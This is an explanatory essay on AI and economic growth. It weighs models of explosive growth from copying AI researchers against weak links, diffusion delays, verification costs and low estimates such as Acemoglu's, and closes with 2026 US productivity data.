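The starting growth rate depends mostly on the price of a copy. In this example, a copy earns back its cost in ten years, so growth starts at 10% a year. The example also assumes that all income is spent on copies and none on consumption, so a real economy with the same prices would grow more slowly. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) similarly concludes that if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would be dramatically faster even if people still did the research.

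Most of the early growth in the example comes from population growth, so the extra output is shared among more people. AI instances need chips and electricity but not houses or holidays, so human incomes could in principle rise along with total output, though which humans benefit would depend on who owns the chips.

### Why richer people stopped having more children

According to Karnofsky, ordinary people sustained a feedback loop between ideas, output and population for most of history. A better plough or crop fed more people, and the larger population had more ideas. The demographic transition, in which birth rates fell as countries grew richer, then broke the link between output and population.

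Economists give several reasons for the fall in birth rates. Once most children survived, parents no longer needed to have six to be sure of raising three. Schooling made each child more expensive, and higher wages meant parents gave up more income for each hour they spent at home. A family whose income doubles today is more likely to buy a bigger house than to have twice as many children. More output now makes people richer rather than more numerous, and growth has been roughly steady instead of accelerating.

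Copying would restore the link because a copy needs no childhood and takes none of a parent's time. Anyone who expects a copy to earn more than it costs has a reason to buy one. AI companies already do something like this when they spend their revenue on chips to run more instances. But the loop is complete only if the copies can do nearly all the work of producing more copies, including mining copper and building power stations. As long as people must do an essential part of that work, the number of people limits growth.

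### Harder ideas and scarce resources

Karnofsky's example assumes that ideas never get harder to find, although he acknowledges that they may. If each person's contribution instead shrinks as technology advances, with the β of 3 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy, the first year in which output doubles is the thirty-fifth rather than the sixteenth.

So in this example, ideas becoming harder to find delays the explosion but does not prevent it. The number of people grows each year by a tenth of output per person, so any rise in productivity speeds up copying, however much research it took.

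This conclusion assumes that twice as many people, with the same technology, always produce twice as much. They might not if they had to share the same land, minerals and sunlight. With β at 3 and λ at 1, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology about 26% better, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. For growth to accelerate, output has to more than double when the number of workers and machines doubles. Without any improvement in technology, the doubling must therefore raise output by at least 59%, since 1.59 × 1.26 is about 2.

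Today's rich economies would probably pass this test easily, because only a small share of their income pays for land and raw materials. Erdil and Besiroglu make a more general argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In standard models of research-driven growth, doubling labour and capital more than doubles output because everyone can use the same ideas, so growth keeps accelerating once output can buy more labour. But land could take a much larger share of income if everything else became plentiful.

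### Whether growth accelerated in the past

Karnofsky argues that the loop fits the past 5,000 years reasonably well, with growth speeding up until the demographic transition. He relies on a statistical model called *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which loosely implies that the economy would become infinite sometime in the next century if the earlier acceleration resumed. He takes this to mean that growth would become enormously faster until it ran into physical limits.

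He also acknowledges that researchers dispute the historical pattern. Nobody measured world output in 3000 BC, so estimates for most of the period are partly guesses. The same figures might fit a few sudden jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with fairly steady growth in between. If so, history is much weaker evidence that more people reliably lead to faster growth. Copies could still pay for more copies, but we would know less about how strong that feedback loop is.

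More recent history is better documented and less encouraging. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's observation that electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet apparently did not change this rate, though many of them made researchers more productive. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

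This is a good reason to doubt that a useful new research tool will raise growth by itself. It is weaker evidence about copies of whole researchers, because none of the earlier inventions could replace the people who used them.

### Weak links

Great progress in one part of an economy can have a small effect on the whole. Charles Jones explains this with the idea of "weak links", which is also the idea behind the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development. The theory is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because the seals stiffened in the cold and leaked, a failure that better engines or computers would not have prevented.

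*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. When machines get much better at a task, it becomes cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Most of their spending then goes to whatever has improved least. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A standard example is a string quartet, which takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did in 1800. In the paper's model, growth ends up depending on the tasks that are hardest to improve. Growth can still explode if machines take over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

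The same thing happens within a job. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. But reading scans is only one of the things radiologists do, and Jones points out that there are now more of them than in 2016 and that they earn more.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much an economy would gain if some of its tasks suddenly became free and unlimited:

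output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of national income that those tasks receive now, and σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, about half the value that Tadepalli uses for research tasks.

| What becomes free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
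| All human cognitive work (a third) | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

With a σ of 0.3, a machine that did all the country's cognitive work for free would therefore produce a one-time gain in output of only 19%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth.

The 19% is probably too low even if σ is right, because the formula holds the output of all the other tasks fixed. It assumes that the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces stop producing instead of becoming nurses or builders. If they all moved to the remaining work and were as productive as the workers and machines already there, output would rise by about 78%. The true figure should lie between the two, since an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician.

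### Jones and Tonetti's projections

The formula treats automation as a single event, but automation usually spreads gradually. Jones and Tonetti built a second model in which new ideas lead to more automation, which helps produce more ideas. To set its parameters, they needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took over each one. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

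Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, the United States would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. On their account, automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. They call their measurement "heroic", and the result depends heavily on it. If ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation are double the true rate, that minimum advantage falls to 0.1 points.

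They then projected two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If all machines start improving as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In this second projection, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

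In the slow scenario, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines can ever take over the last 3% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the remaining tasks might include rewiring an old building and calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Nobody can tell from today's growth figures whether such tasks will eventually stop a growth explosion.

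The long-run outcome depends on a number Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. In the slow future Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, so growth would eventually reach 19% a year, although this would take a very long time. In the fast one Φ is 2.06. A small error in Φ could therefore turn eventual stability into an explosion while hardly changing the next few decades.

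Charles Jones later presented faster projections from the same model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fast future now reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

### If weak links disappear quickly

The speed of automation is probably the main point of dispute. When the shares of income going to workers and machines are steady, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that

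growth in income per person ≈ 0.5% + 1.43 x

where x is the percentage by which the share of tasks done by people shrinks each year. The 0.5% is how fast people themselves improve, and the 1.43 follows from a σ of 0.3. If the human share shrinks by 1.7% a year, as in the slow future, growth is about 2.9% once other influences have faded. If it shrinks by 20% a year, growth is about 29%, even though weak links are just as important as before.

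In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show how automation might spread that quickly. Their model has a research loop, in which several fields help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. The model also has an economic loop like Karnofsky's, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

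In a simulation based on recent AI trends, where AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other fields, output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The six-year figure is hard to take literally, because well before output became infinite, the economy would have to build chip factories and power stations in weeks. The result is more useful as a reply to the idea that ordinary weak links make an explosion impossible. Weak links limit output at any given moment, but the limit rises as AI takes them over. A growing economy could also buy more chips, which partly addresses the worry that software research would run short of computing power.

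Physical work might be the slowest to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, can take machines far more computation than mathematics does. In the paper's example, a physical task needs ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one. AI takes over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92.

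The eighty-year gap between office work and physical work comes mostly from the assumption that computing power grows by only 22% a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate a ten-million-fold difference would close in seven years. Growth that fast can't last for long, and someone would still have to build the robots, but eighty years seems far too long.

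Economists as a group expect much less than explosive growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists what would happen if AI abilities advanced extremely quickly by 2030. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the economists predicted annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. They disagreed much more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so news of a more capable model may do little to resolve their disagreement.

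### Acemoglu's low estimate

One of the lowest well-known estimates comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. The method is to multiply the share of work that AI affects by how much cheaper it makes that work:

20% of work that AI could affect × 23% of that work worth automating within ten years × 14% lower costs ≈ 0.7%

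That is the total for the decade, before a further reduction for difficult tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) explains that most of the evidence on savings came from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that Acemoglu expected smaller savings on work that depends heavily on context.

The multiplication is sensible for small changes, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. If AI halved the cost of half of all work, the same method would give a gain of 25%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his estimate. The inputs also date from 2024, when AI agents could do far less than they can now. In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim 2026), Acemoglu says AI will likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade. This suggests that he now expects more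 automation than his estimate assumed, although replacing workers does not always raise productivity much.

More importantly for copied researchers, the calculation counts only savings on existing work and leaves out any gain from faster discovery. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published forecasts, includes one that counts both. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and they do 60% of the economy's work, output rises by 18% over ten years, and then the gain stops growing. If those workers also invent things faster, annual growth is a further percentage point higher. After thirty years, that extra point adds about 35% to output, nearly twice the one-off gain.

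### From a discovery to its use

A discovery adds nothing to economic growth until people use it. Somebody first has to check it, a regulator may have to approve it, and companies have to invest in it and learn to work with it. These steps can delay growth or limit it.

If every new drug waits two years for approval, the wait delays the benefits of faster research without reducing them. When researchers start finding ten times as many drugs, ten times as many reach patients two years later. But if the regulator can review only fifty drugs a year, the extra discoveries just lengthen the queue, and copied researchers would make it much longer.

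Some delays come from rules that a government could change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine whose makers announced their trial results almost a month before the US regulator's advisers met to discuss it. One possible reason for the gap is a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

Checking AI's work is more likely to limit growth. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of producing work with AI will keep falling while the cost of checking it will not, because checking takes human time. They think this explains why people first adopted AI for conversation, pictures and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. They also expect good checkers to become scarcer, since people become experts partly by doing the junior work that AI now takes over.

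Software can do some of the checking, as it did for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI reviewers could do more, but Catalini and colleagues warn that they may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent ones, which is a good reason to take this warning seriously. Companies could also use unchecked work, which would raise output at first but cause losses later when the mistakes were discovered.

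Investment and adoption have often taken decades. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that American factories did not finish switching to electricity until the 1940s, about sixty years after Edison opened his first power stations. At first, many factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which often meant waiting until the old building wore out.

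AI instances could shorten this stage because they can use the same computers and documents as human employees. A company might give an instance a job without rebuilding anything first, and the instance could then help plan the rebuilding. But someone still has to decide what the AI may do and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. Their view is compatible with a very large effect that arrives slowly.

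Competition is the main reason the economy might change faster than they expect. If a new company staffed mostly by AI could undercut an old one, growth would not depend on the old one reorganizing. This seems most likely in software and least likely in hospitals, schools and electricity supply, where a newcomer needs permission, buildings or both.

### Whether more papers could slow science

The steps between discovery and use can turn extra research into growth only if that research produces extra discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that it might instead lead to fewer. The number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the measures they review, progress has been steady or has slowed. They say that using AI to write more papers is like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

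Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bottleneck in scientific progress is scientists' limited attention, which Chu and Evans also suggested as the reason famous papers dominate large fields. Limited attention makes unusual ideas risky to work on, because readers may miss them. Universities reward people for publishing often, which AI makes easier. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI spreads errors faster than scientists can find them. They had already found that mistakes in using machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Another group reviewed over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found none that was clinically useful.

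Extra effort can also go into improving a wrong theory. Geologists once thought mountains formed because the Earth was cooling, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no number of papers on cooling would have amounted to the discovery that continents move.

More recent evidence partly supports them. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive to begin with, and a 4.6% narrowing is small beside a threefold increase in papers. AI can also draw attention to neglected subjects. After AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins with unknown structures, research on those proteins increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

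The argument is strong for AI that helps people write papers in today's universities. It is weaker for a company with a million AI researchers, which would have no reason to reward them for publishing and could have them read far more than people do. Such a company would still need a way to recognize its best ideas, and AI models are not yet good at this.

Companies have their own reasons to be cautious. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which encourages more radical inventions. It also helps competitors, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before something better replaces it. Under some conditions, companies pursue more radical inventions as AI automates the first research tasks, then less radical ones as it automates more. Technology can still advance faster in this model, because the smaller steps come more often.

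### US growth in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This is well above the usual rate, but it is weak evidence of what AI can do for productivity. Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and part of the rise came from building data centres, which counts as output whether or not the AI they run turns out to be useful.

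Output per hour of work is a better guide. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that it had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. That rate is ordinary for the past century.

Some of the forecasts below are for total output and others are for income per person or productivity, but the forecasts differ from each other by far more than these measures do.

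| Forecast | Predicted growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year extra, for ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year extra, for ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, if AI continues past automation | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, if AI advances very fast | 3.5% by 2050 |
| Jones and Tonetti, if all machines improve like computers | Over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
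| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues, if AI does all software research and 5% of other research | Infinite within six years |

The productivity figure fits all of the first four rows, so it can't be used to choose between them. An extra 0.7 points would be hard to notice in a single year, since productivity growth often changes by more than that for unrelated reasons. The figure does count against Jones and Tonetti's fast future, which starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%. The economy has clearly not followed that path, although it could speed up later.

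The last row is harder to test because AI does not yet do all software research. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with research, while national productivity has grown at its usual rate. Both sides could have predicted this. Those who expect weak links to dominate would say that better AI models are one strong link among many, while those who expect an explosion would say that AI has only begun to take over research and that other industries will feel the effects later.

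National output figures could also miss some of the most valuable results. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. Most people would probably value that more than another percentage point of growth, but the figures would record it mainly as changes in medical spending and how long people work.
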